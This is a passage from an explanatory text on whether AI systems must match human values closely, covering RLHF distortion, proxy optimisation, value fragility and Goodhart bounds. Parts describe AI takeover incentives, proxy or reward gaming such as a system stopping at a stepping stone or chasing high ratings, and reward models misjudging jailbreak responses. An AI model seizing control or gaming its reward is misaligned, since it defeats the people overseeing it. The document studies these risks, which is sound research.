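| Average of the three | 33 | 15 | 50% |

The pooled choices show a tie, even though the grant answer is worth more than twice as much on average. The first student's gap is over four times as wide as the others', but it moves her choices only about twice as far from an even split, so the other two students' choices offset hers. The same tie would appear if all three students were indifferent, or if each student's preference were reversed and the essay answer were the more valuable one. A method that uses only the pooled choices can't distinguish these groups.

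Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value this can lose. They define a training method's *distortion* as the highest average value any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average value the method achieves, for the group of people on which the method does worst. A distortion of 1 means no loss. In the example, choosing the essay answer reduces value by a factor of 100/46, or about 2.2.

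They prove that if each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

where each person's values lie between 0 and 1, and β measures how decisively people choose. If people pick their worst option over their best 1 per cent of the time, β is about 4.60 and the limit is about 2.34. The proof uses a group much like the three students, but with many options. A small minority cares intensely about one option, everyone else slightly prefers all the others, and the groups are of such a size that every comparison is an even split. A method then has to guess which option is special, and with enough options it will almost always guess wrong.

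The limit depends strongly on how often people make mistakes. If they pick their worst option over their best in 12 per cent of cases, β is about 2 and the limit falls to 1.31. As their choices become more consistent, the limit rises without bound. Careful raters may therefore reveal less about degrees of value than careless ones.

RLHF can do worse than this limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled choices ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each would win against the others. An option therefore ranks high by winning often, largely regardless of how much is at stake. Gölz and colleagues show that if nothing holds the language model close to its starting point, RLHF's distortion can exceed the limit but never the square of the limit, which is about 5.5 when β is 4.60.

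Keeping the language model close to its starting point, as developers normally do, can make the loss grow exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer that the language model hardly ever gives. To fit those comparisons well, the reward model fits the rarer ones, between answers that the language model does give, poorly. The constraint then keeps the language model from shifting to the well-measured answer, so training can only favor some of the badly measured answers over others. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss is when raters compare answers drawn from the language model itself.

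Another method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, offers some support for relying on rankings. It looks for a policy whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other permitted policy. It uses only comparisons, and its distortion never exceeds the limit of 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues consider quite reasonable for a worst case. Better pooling can therefore remove much of the danger without measuring degrees of value, though the guarantee still depends on people's mistakes following the Bradley-Terry model.

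Similar problems arise when a dataset mixes different goals. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The reward model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful response higher in 3.7 per cent of cases, and the one trained on both goals did so in 25.1 per cent. The pooled comparisons had not established how much helpfulness would make up for a given harm.

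To fix this, they predicted a range of scores for each response and judged the response by the bottom of its range, which penalises responses that look good by one goal and bad by the other. The best version cut the rate to 13.4 per cent. It judged helpfulness with 66.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary reward model.

### Recovering lost intensities

Developers sometimes discard information about degree that they already have. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent projects replace conflicting judgements with the majority's verdict before training, so a narrow majority looks the same as unanimous agreement.

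Keeping the split would not be enough, because an even split can come from people who are all indifferent or from two camps that feel strongly. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can reveal the mix of preferences in a population, under certain assumptions about its structure. Asking people to pick the best of three options can also reveal it.

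Response times may also help measure how much more a person values one option than another, since people tend to choose faster when the gap is wide. *ResponseRank* (2025) used response times on synthetic data and recovered the sizes of the gaps significantly better than the Bradley-Terry model did. It also predicted new choices more accurately, even though response times don't directly show which option a person prefers. This is a reason to collect information about degree even if only a correct ranking is needed. The advantage over Bradley-Terry shrank as the response times became noisier.

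A developer may not need to measure many values directly. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that adding a few questions about actual values to complete rankings keeps the worst-case loss within a constant factor, however many strategies there are. The number of questions grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. The researchers suggest that raters could flag especially bad answers or say how large a particular improvement is.

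Even if each person's values were measured accurately, comparing them would still require a common scale, as it did for the three students. Gölz and colleagues assume such a scale when they average values between 0 and 1 across people. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's sums of money by the standard deviation of those sums, which in effect gives every rater the same spread of values. Using the raw sums would favour people with more money. The student who needs a grant, for example, might be able to offer less for information about it than her classmates would pay for help with an essay. Giving more weight to strong preferences also has risks, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

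## The case that values must match almost exactly

The faulty models discussed so far include everything the person cared about, but put some of it in the wrong order or the wrong distance apart. A model could also be right about nearly everything people value but leave out one part entirely. Some researchers argue that if a very powerful AI acted on such a model, almost all of the future's value could be lost.

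### The fragility of value

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this view in his essay *Value is Fragile*. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. The future needn't look human to satisfy him. He would count a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand as a success, but he expects that a future without those inherited values would be dull.

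Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, meaning people's wish not to keep doing the same thing. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values except this one. It finds the experience it rates highest and replays it until the end of time. Another imagined mind knows which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real. It feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one value whose omission alone would be ruinous, but he doesn't think this is true of every value.

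One objection is that any intelligent system would develop boredom, because a system that never tries anything new will miss better options. Yudkowsky replies that an efficient system explores until further exploration is unlikely to help, then spends most of its time on the best option it has found. People still want variety after they have found a favourite, which he regards as an accident of human evolution.

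The Alignment Forum's entry on *Complexity of value* distinguishes complexity from fragility. Human values are complex if a few simple rules cannot sum them up. They are fragile if losing even a small part of the rules that describe them could lead to results that most people would find unacceptable. The entry compares this to a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend. Something can be complex without being fragile. For example, a shopper who forgets one item on a long, detailed list still brings home most of the dinner.

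The mind without boredom has slightly wrong values in that it lacks one rule out of many, but its scores are badly wrong. It gives its highest score to endless repetition, which most people would put near the bottom. This is the same kind of error as in the earlier example of 10,000 outcomes, where a model scored a worthless outcome at 200. It also violates ordering agreement, because the mind ranks repetition above a varied life. The example is therefore a better argument for getting every outcome that a very thorough search could reach roughly right, including outcomes nobody has thought of, than for measuring degrees of value more finely.

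In its general form, the fragility claim is that slightly different values tend to lead to very different futures under extreme optimisation. In everyday work, an AI whose ideas of helpfulness and honesty were slightly off would probably behave much like one that had them right, because both would choose among familiar options. Their behaviour would diverge once they searched widely enough to find unfamiliar options that score highly on one set of values and badly on the other. Much less optimisation is needed when the values differ greatly. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would produce little that people care about, even if it pursued that goal half-heartedly.

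The general claim could also apply between two people with slightly different values, since nothing in it is specific to machines. That depends partly on whether their values would converge after careful reflection. If they would, the initial difference does no harm. Otherwise, each person should expect to dislike a future optimised for the other, and a developer who wants an almost exact match has to decide whose values to match.

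### A good future and a survivable one

Avoiding human extinction is a much lower bar than realising most of the future's potential value, because most of that value can be lost even if nobody is killed. Yudkowsky himself sets the lower bar in *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. When he calls alignment lethally difficult, he means that current techniques are not on course to achieve "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1". He is not talking about matching a superintelligence to exact human values or settling moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out a vital task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

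In that essay, he doubts that developers can steer a powerful AI towards even a very modest goal. They have to train it at a level of ability where mistakes are survivable, hope that the training carries over to a level where mistakes are not, and succeed on the first critical try. His pessimism therefore doesn't depend on how small an error in the AI's values would be fatal.

Of the four standards, this lower bar is closest to verdict agreement, but it requires agreement on only one verdict, that killing everyone is forbidden. The AI has to respect that verdict in every situation it meets, which may be very hard to ensure. It doesn't have to know how much better one good future is than another.

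Fragility could still make a catastrophe more likely. If people would see little value in the AI's ideal future, the AI may see little value in theirs, which gives it more to gain from taking control. How much this matters depends on how difficult taking control would be. An AI that could get 99 per cent of what it valued under human control might still act to get the last 1 per cent if taking control were easy and safe, but only an AI with much more to gain would try if failure were likely and would leave it far worse off.

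### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed a mathematical model of this kind of failure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* explains the model and revises its conclusions. The model represents the world as a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. Each feature has a minimum, and having more of any feature uses up limited resources. The true values depend on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. An AI system changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

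Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximizing the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its minimum. If one of those features were still above its minimum, lowering it would free some resources without changing the proxy. Using those resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

Neth illustrates the result with a university department that counts publications as a proxy for research success. At first, aiming for more papers improves the research. But time is limited and the department doesn't measure originality or significance, so the staff eventually publish many variations on the same paper.

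Neth also gives a numerical example. Let *x* be happiness and *y* beauty, with neither able to fall below 0. True value is *x* + *y*, and resources limit the two features so that

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the last. The best achievable state divides the resources equally, so that 2^*x* and 2^*y* are both 10. Happiness and beauty are then about 3.32 each, and true value is about 6.64.

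Now suppose that beauty is hard to measure, so the system maximises happiness alone. Beauty falls to 0, where 2^*y* is 1. That leaves 19 for happiness, which rises to about 4.25, as does true value. If the world started with 3 units of each feature, true value has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, true value has risen from 4 to 4.25, so maximising the incomplete proxy was better than doing nothing.

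The model does not specify which route the system takes. The system could start from the first starting point and use up the spare resources before it cuts beauty.

| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| After using the spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| After cutting beauty to 2 | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| After cutting beauty to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
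| After cutting beauty to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The last step gives up one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness, and this raises the proxy score. A system that stopped at the second stage would have done well.

### When leaving something out does harm

The proof shows that the omitted features fall to their minimum, but not that this makes the world worse. To show that it does, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called *compactness*. It requires that, for any level of true value, the states within the resource limit that are worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the features' minimums. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep trading one feature for another indefinitely without true value falling below that level. If the condition holds, maximising a proxy will push true value below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far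 enough.

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm. The example of happiness and beauty meets the condition, yet true value rises when the world starts with 2 units of each, because beauty can't fall below 0. If beauty could fall to −1, true value would end at about 3.29, lower than at the start.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it rules out any values under which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose true value is 1 / (1 + e^−(*x* + *y*)), which squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same and the proxy still leads to the same bad state, but compactness no longer holds.

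Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the world today.

| Condition | What happens if a system maximises the proxy | What the condition assumes about true values |
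|---|---|---|
| Compactness | True value falls below any chosen level, if some omitted feature can fall far enough | They have degrees, up to a change of zero and unit |
| Minimal Balance | The system misses the best affordable state | Some state is best |
| Actual Balance | The world ends up worse than it started | They put states in order, though some pairs may have no ranking |

The numerical example meets Minimal Balance whether the world starts with 2 or 3 units of each feature. It meets Actual Balance when the world starts with 3 but not when it starts with 2, because the state with no beauty is then an improvement.

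Neth supports Minimal Balance by imagining the features as people bargaining over a fixed budget. The proxy is like a deal among only some of them, and a deal that is good for everyone would be unlikely to give nothing to all those left out. Actual Balance is more demanding because it assumes that the present world already has a reasonable mix of the things that matter. This is plausible for a research department whose papers have some significance, but less plausible for a world already short of whatever the proxy leaves out.

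Neth's conditions make the case against incomplete proxies harder to dismiss, because someone who doubts that values come in degrees can still accept that some states are better than others, which is enough for Actual Balance. But a condition about order doesn't measure how much is lost. If true value is a plain sum, the state with no beauty falls short of the best state by 36 per cent of the distance between the worst and best attainable states. If it is the squeezed sum, the shortfall is less than 3 per cent. The states are ranked the same way in both cases, so Actual Balance can't be used to tell a disaster from a minor loss. Yudkowsky's claim that almost everything would be lost is about degree, so it needs further support.

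Neth measures how much value is lost by pursuing an incomplete proxy. Maximising happiness alone leads to a true value 2.40 points below the best. If discovering and pursuing the true values would itself lose more than 2.40 points, maximising happiness alone is the better choice.

The model is also stronger evidence about omissions than about imprecision. Neth points out that it doesn't directly cover a proxy that includes every feature but with the wrong weights. In the same example, suppose the proxy gives happiness slightly too much weight, as in 1.1*x* + 0.9*y*. The system ends with about 3.46 units of happiness and 3.17 of beauty, and true value is 6.63 instead of 6.64. With three times as much weight on happiness as on beauty, true value is still 6.23. Beauty falls to 0 only when the weight on happiness is at least 19 times the weight on beauty. In this example, a rough idea of beauty's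 importance is enough to avoid most of the loss.

As another remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest repeatedly changing the proxy. At each stage, the proxy should include the features with the largest and smallest effects on true value relative to the resources they use, while the other features stay constant. They prove that, assuming compactness, this leads to the best state. Neth objects that this method requires knowing how every feature affects true value in every state, and a developer who knew that would have little need for a proxy.

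### Value as a product of factors

The loss is larger if the parts of value multiply instead of adding up. If true value were happiness times beauty, the system that maximised happiness alone would end with 4.25 × 0 = 0. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that the value of the future may well have this structure.

They set the value of human extinction at 0 and the value of a *best feasible future* at 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They value the futures in between by comparing them with gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of a best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. They call any future worth more than 0.5 *mostly great*.

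Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which 100 billion people live happy, free lives and have ended war, environmental destruction and almost all animal suffering. They argue that such a world could still have a serious flaw that few of its inhabitants noticed. It might mistreat digital minds, if these can have interests, or be far smaller than it should be. If its people had instead redesigned themselves to feel constant bliss, they might have lost friendship and understanding, which would be a tragedy on some theories of wellbeing and no loss at all on others. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which theory is right, but they argue that there is often no option that is safe on most reasonable moral views.

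If the value of the future is a product of several factors, one low factor is enough to make the total low. Suppose there are five factors, each between 0 and 1. If every factor is 0.9, the future is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If four factors are 1 and the fifth is 0.1, the future is worth only 0.1, even though the factors average 0.82.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider what happens if each factor takes an independent random value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. On these assumptions, only about 1.5 per cent of futures are at least half as good as that one.

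The product model also gives an idea of how much precision is necessary. To keep 90 per cent of the maximum value, each of five equally good factors has to be at about 0.98, and each of 20 at about 0.995. This standard is demanding and gets stricter as the number of factors grows, but missing it slightly on one factor loses only slightly more value.

The random model probably overstates the difficulty if the factors tend to go right or wrong together. A society that reasons well about digital minds may also reason well about wellbeing. If all five factors always had the same value, the average future would be worth one-sixth, over five times as much as when the factors are independent. The factors could also go right or wrong together in an AI that learned its values from people, because a good method of learning would probably help with every factor.

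### Why most moral views may be demanding

The product is only an illustration, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also examine which general moral views make a mostly great future hard to reach. They call these views "fussy" and the others "easygoing".

On some views, value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, without limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would get one 20-billionth of the available value. To get most of it, a civilisation would have to use most of the resources within reach, and use them in almost exactly the right way, because the best uses probably produce far more value than nearly all the others.

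An upper limit on value doesn't necessarily remove the need for a near-exact match. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, then humanity's contribution is so small that its value still grows almost in proportion to the resources used, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight.

A limit on the difference that humanity makes is more promising, but much depends on how a view combines good and bad things. If the view limits each separately and then adds the results, a vast civilisation can easily get close to the limit for good things. But the civilisation can still fail to be mostly great if it devotes just one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad things, because at that size this share is a star system's worth of resources.

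The easygoing views subtract the bad from the good first and then apply the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill find these implausible. A civilisation might have a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad things. On these views, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn its future from one no better than extinction into a mostly great one. If there is no limit on how bad the future can be, such views may also favour extinction to avoid a small risk of something terrible.

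These conclusions are in tension with how Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value. If a common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.6, a 60 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of the utopia. They acknowledge that this is unintuitive. By their definition, anyone who would refuse the gamble after careful thought values the utopia at more than 0.6, and a future worth that much is mostly great.

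They can reply that such people are making a moral mistake, and they doubt that further reflection would make people more easygoing. But that is a claim about which moral view is correct. A developer trying to capture the values people actually hold has a wider target if most people would refuse the gamble. In any case, Moorhouse and MacAskill don't conclude that humanity will miss the target, since people could aim for it deliberately.

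### A slight error with a severe result

Most of the errors so far involve leaving something out. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes one that omits nothing and comes instead from treating a means to an end as partly an end in itself.

In Van Roy's example, a system is always in one of three situations. The ordinary situation has a reward of 0. From there the system can try to move on, but it rarely succeeds. When it does, it reaches a stepping stone with a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which has a large reward, and then return to the ordinary situation.

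Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and each attempt to leave the ordinary situation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A full cycle takes 1,002 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.1 points a step, which is the best any policy can do. The worst policy is to reach the stepping stone and stay there, which earns −1 point a step.

Suppose the proxy mixes the reward of each situation with its prospects, meaning the later rewards it makes possible. The stepping stone has excellent prospects because the goal is only one step away. A proxy that is 94 per cent reward and 6 per cent prospects gives the stepping stone about +5, while the ordinary situation stays at 0 and the goal at about 100. Under this proxy, staying on the stepping stone earns 5 points a step, while completing the cycle earns only about 0.1 a step. A system that maximises the proxy therefore stays on the stepping stone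 forever and gets the worst possible true reward.

Van Roy reports a theorem that generalises the example. The same thing happens however small the share of prospects in the proxy, provided the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach. So for any error of this kind, however slight, there is a goal for which it is disastrous, but the theorem doesn't show that a slight error is disastrous in every environment.

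The proxy misjudges the stepping stone by only 6 points on a scale from −1 to 100, but that error turns a penalty into a reward and ranks the stepping stone above the ordinary situation. The damage depends on this reversal. If the proxy had scored the stepping stone below 0, staying there could never have been the best policy, because the system could have stayed in the ordinary situation instead. Ranking just three situations correctly would have been enough to avoid the worst result.

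An error of 6 points is large compared with what the system can achieve. The goal is worth 100 points, but the system can reach it so rarely that the best and worst policies differ by only 1.1 points a step, and the error is more than five times that. A developer who sets a tolerance as a percentage of the highest reward could therefore allow errors much larger than the difference between the best and worst policies.

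Van Roy describes something similar in a system trained on people's comparisons of clips from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the system stopped at the top of the ladder. Van Roy's explanation is that people preferred clips that brought the player closer to the key, and the reward model rewarded closeness for its own sake.

The faulty proxy gives a reward at every step just for being in a promising place. The corrected reward-shaping bonuses in the charger example did not have this fault, because a robot that stood still earned nothing, however close it was to the charger.

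As a remedy, Van Roy suggests that the learning method assume people judge a clip by both the rewards in it and the prospects at its end, rather than by the rewards alone. The method can then estimate rewards and prospects separately from the same choices.

### Values that are not fragile

Two values can differ a great deal and be fragile in only one direction. A person who only wants at least one paperclip to exist would be perfectly satisfied by a future in which a machine makes as many as possible. But a future with only one paperclip would have little value to a machine that wants as many as possible.

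Values that focus on preventing harm are another exception. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering would have little objection to a lifeless universe of paperclips, staples or rocks. An AI that served her would need to be accurate about what causes suffering, but it could be wrong about much else.

An AI could also give some weight to how well things go by other people's standards. Suppose it controlled Moorhouse and MacAskill's 20 billion galaxies and left 1 per cent of them, or 200 million, for people to use as they wished. That might give people whose values are easy to satisfy nearly everything they could want, but people for whom value grows in proportion to resources would get at most about 1 per cent of the potential value.

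This kind of concern requires an AI to understand what would count as helping people, but not to share their values in every detail. If it had a distorted idea of what they wanted, or mixed in its own preferences, its help could go wrong in the same ways as any other proxy. The AI would need to know less if people were left free to decide how to use their share.

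## The case that a close approximation is enough

The mind without boredom makes one enormous error by giving its highest score to endless repetition. People who think an approximation is enough agree that such an error would be disastrous, but deny that every imperfect model must contain one. They argue that if a model is only slightly wrong about each outcome, a system that acts on it will choose an outcome only slightly worse than the best available, however hard it searches.

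### A small error everywhere causes a small loss

The argument rests on a short proof. Suppose the learned value of every outcome is within *e* points of its true value, and the system chooses the outcome with the highest learned value. Then:

- The true value of the chosen outcome is at least its learned value minus *e*.
- The learned value of the chosen outcome is at least that of the truly best outcome, or the system would have chosen the best one instead.
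- The learned value of the best outcome is at least its true value minus *e*.

It follows that the chosen outcome is worth at least as much as the best outcome minus 2*e*, so regret is at most 2*e*.

Suppose a model scores plans from 0 to 100, and each score is within 5 points of what the plan is worth. A system that chooses the highest-scoring plan can then lose at most 10 points. For example, the best plan is worth 90, but the model scores it at 85. Another plan is worth 81, but the model scores it at 86. The system chooses the second plan and loses 9 points. A loss that large is possible only if the model underrates the best plan and overrates the chosen one. If it had underrated both by 5 points, the system would have chosen correctly.

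The limit on the loss is the same for ten outcomes as for ten billion, so a wider search doesn't raise it. John Wentworth gives this argument in a comment on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a forum post about a mathematical model of the law. He concludes that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation, and that the trouble comes from proxies that stop being even roughly right outside familiar conditions.

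The proof also covers decisions under risk. An expected value is a weighted average of the values of outcomes, so if each value is off by at most *e*, the average is too. The manager who values her old software at 80 wants the new version installed only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent. An agent that puts the old software at 75 chooses wrongly only when the chance is between 75 and 80 per cent. The two options are then nearly equal, so she loses at most 5 points of expected value. With the model that put the old software at 20, she could lose up to 60, although it ranked the outcomes correctly.

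How small the error must be depends on how well the system can do. In Van Roy's stepping-stone example, the best policy earns only about 0.1 points a step, so guaranteeing half of that would require an error below about 0.025 points in each situation.

A tolerance that sounds generous can also be hard to meet. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. A model within 0.05 of the truth everywhere would guarantee a future worth at least 0.9, if a best feasible future were available. But the model's score for a world of constant bliss without friendship would have to be within 0.05 of the truth, which means settling a question on which theories of wellbeing disagree.

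### Why a small average error is not enough

The average error can be low even when one error is large, as in the earlier example of 10,000 outcomes. A system could be choosing among a million plans worth between 0 and 100 points, with a model that is exact except that it overrates one worthless plan by 1,000 points. The average error would be only 0.001 points, but the system would choose the worthless plan.

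With a million plans, the error on a single plan can be as much as a million times the average error. To guarantee that no plan is off by more than 5 points, the average error would have to be no more than 0.000005 points. Spot checks don't help much either, because a developer who tested 10,000 of the plans at random would have a 99 per cent chance of missing a single badly misjudged plan.

Abram Demski raises this problem in a comment on *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, a forum post that derives similar limits on regret. He thinks it is often very unrealistic to assume a limit on the error at every outcome, and more plausible that the average error is low over some collection of plans, such as those people might think of. He expects a few very large errors elsewhere, for example where a system can completely manipulate its own measure of success, and a system that searches for the highest score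 may well choose one of those cases. The danger grows with the size of the search, at a rate that depends partly on how common very large errors are.

Wentworth's own examples fit this pattern. When the British offered a reward for dead snakes to get rid of wild ones, people started farming snakes. Soviet factories rewarded for the number of nails they made produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Counting dead snakes might have been a reasonable measure while people were catching wild ones, but it was worthless once there were snake farms.

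The errors can also involve ordinary options. In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant recalls deciding at age 20 to maximise the number of pages read each day, and switching to lighter books as a result. Light books are not unusual, so this doesn't seem like a failure to generalise. The example is still consistent with the proof, because the page count was never close to the true value of reading. It scores 300 pages of a thriller six times as highly as 50 pages of a difficult textbook, even if the reader would get more from the textbook.

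The participants broadly agree that a model can be slightly off as long as it is roughly right everywhere. One participant, a reader of light books, first objects that some situations are too unlikely to matter, but accepts that in practice the model must be roughly right in those too, because nobody can predict which situations a powerful AI will create.

Whether an AI's values are "roughly right" also depends on how one measures the distance between two sets of values. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* uses an average that gives equal weight to every action in every situation. One of the researchers explains that two sets of values can be far apart on this measure even if they look close in the situations a system usually meets. As training changes the system's behaviour, it meets more of the situations where they differ. A commenter raises the opposite concern, that two sets of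 values could agree in a vast number of improbable situations but disagree in the few likely ones.

### Which errors matter

Staying within *e* of the truth everywhere is enough to keep the loss small, but it isn't always necessary. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that small changes to a description of someone's values usually have small effects. Suppose a room at *t* degrees is worth 100 − (*t* − 20)² points to the person in it, so 20 degrees is ideal. If the heating system's model has the ideal at 21 degrees instead, the system heats the room to 21 and the person loses 1 point. At 0 degrees, the model is off by 41 points (−341 instead of −300), but this error is harmless because the true and learned values both rank a freezing room far below a warm one.

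But putting a minus sign in front of the whole formula is also a small change to the description, and it produces the worst possible result. The heating system would make the room as hot or as cold as it could. *Formalizing the fragility of values* therefore predicts that a substantial share of the approximations that might end up in an AI would lead to catastrophe, and another substantial share to a good outcome.

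*Bounding Goodhart's Law* works out which errors do the damage. It divides regret into three parts:

- how much the learned values underrate the best policy
- how far the system's policy falls short of the best policy, judged by the learned values
- how much the learned values overrate the system's policy

If each part is at most *e*, regret is at most 3*e*. If the system finds the policy with the highest learned value, the second part is at most zero, so the limit is again 2*e*.

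Underrating something therefore does no harm if the best policy would have avoided it anyway. Overrating something matters only if the system pursues it, but systems tend to pursue whatever their models overrate. The post recommends giving low scores to anything the model has little information about. But the model would then also give low scores to good options that nobody had thought of.

The post illustrates the difference with a system that can choose any position on a line. Position 1 is worth one point, and every other position is worth nothing. Two models try to capture this:

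| Position | True value | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The first model sends the system to position 0.999, which is very near the right position but gets it nothing. The second model is off by 10 points at position 2, but it sends the system to position 1, where it gets everything. The post concludes that giving the wrong value to the right things is "not too bad", while giving a high value to the wrong things is bad.

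This example is too favourable to that conclusion, because only one position is worth anything, so the system never has to choose between two good things. Suppose position 3 is worth half a point. A model that scores position 1 at 0.4 and position 3 at 0.5 assigns value only to good positions, but the system following it goes to position 3 and gets half a point instead of one. Misjudging how good the right things are does little harm only if the errors are small compared with the differences in value between them.

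The calculation also works with any other standard of comparison in place of the best policy, such as what people already do. If the learned values don't underrate people's behaviour or overrate the system's, the system will do about as well as people, or better. *Bounding Goodhart's Law* sketches a training method based on this idea. Developers fit a model to examples of human behaviour whose true value they know, taking care that it doesn't underrate those examples. They then train a system to score well on the model, lower the model's scores for whatever the system does, and repeat.

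The post calls this a very flawed proposal, meant only to show how such limits might be useful. One flaw is that the method lowers the score of everything new the system tries, good or bad, which pushes it back towards copying people. Another commenter points out that the limits assume the system knows how the world works and that nobody is trying to exploit its values.

### Learned values and written-down values

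In the best-known examples of fragile values, someone writes down what matters and forgets an item, such as boredom or consciousness. The researcher Katja Grace doubts that these examples are a good guide to systems that learn from data. She compares the two approaches to two ways of producing a picture of a face. Someone who describes a face from scratch could forget to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on pictures of faces also learns faces imperfectly, but its output will usually look very much like a face.

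Grace expects learned values to match human values much more closely than a written list would, though not exactly, and therefore to be much less likely to destroy everything of value. Even a written list might do better than the examples suggest. Those examples come from a writer spending an hour or so imagining what a careless person would leave out, whereas a hundred people could spend a hundred years on a real list. She also argues that people may be able to correct an AI's errors before its influence grows too large.

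The usual objection is that an optimiser seeks out the errors in an approximation. *Value generalisation theory of change* argues that an AI will "search the weird edges of its goals" for ways to score highly, and that the score is most likely to differ there from what people wanted. Producing a typical face is a different task from finding the image that a face detector scores highest, which may not look like a face at all. Grace's comparison is therefore more reassuring about an AI that proposes plans similar to those people already approve of than about one that searches every possible plan for the top score.

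More data might narrow the gap. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant imagines giving an AI a trillion examples of happy situations, such as picnics, camping trips and films with friends. The AI wouldn't learn exactly the same idea of happiness as the person who chose the examples, but it might learn one that was right in every respect that mattered. For example, the participant would be content if the AI preferred happy people to be computer emulations, but horrified if it created beings that acted happy and felt nothing.

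This case also shows a limit to what an AI can learn from examples. Every happy person in the examples would be both conscious and biological, so even a trillion examples would not show which feature matters. The AI would have to learn that in some other way, perhaps from what people have written about consciousness.

The other participant is more worried about the ratings. A visitor might spend 95 per cent of a day at a theme park in queues, but the queues might make up only 30 per cent of their memory of it. An AI that learned to predict the visitor's rating perfectly would also learn this mistake. Yudkowsky similarly argues in *AGI Ruin* that human raters make systematic errors and that a faithful model of their ratings will include those errors.

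This participant expects that heavy training on ratings would produce an AI that pursued high ratings rather than happiness, but thinks things might turn out all right if developers could get an AI to pursue its own roughly human concept of happiness. On this view, an imprecise concept of happiness is less of a problem than an AI that pursues something else.

### How much information a safe approximation needs

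A model can be roughly right everywhere only if it contains enough information about what people value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the amount needed is prohibitively large. They study systems that judge actions only by outcomes. In their setup, a designer sends the system a message about the true values, and the system builds a proxy from the message and finds the policy that maximises it. The length of the message limits how much information about the true values the proxy can contain. For instance, ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 sets of values.

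They define a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorant system. A robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would do everything in its power to achieve it, and might leave the world unrecognisable. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two. They prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable system will end up below the threshold unless its proxy contains a very large amount of information about the true values. This holds whether the designer wrote the proxy by hand or trained it on data.

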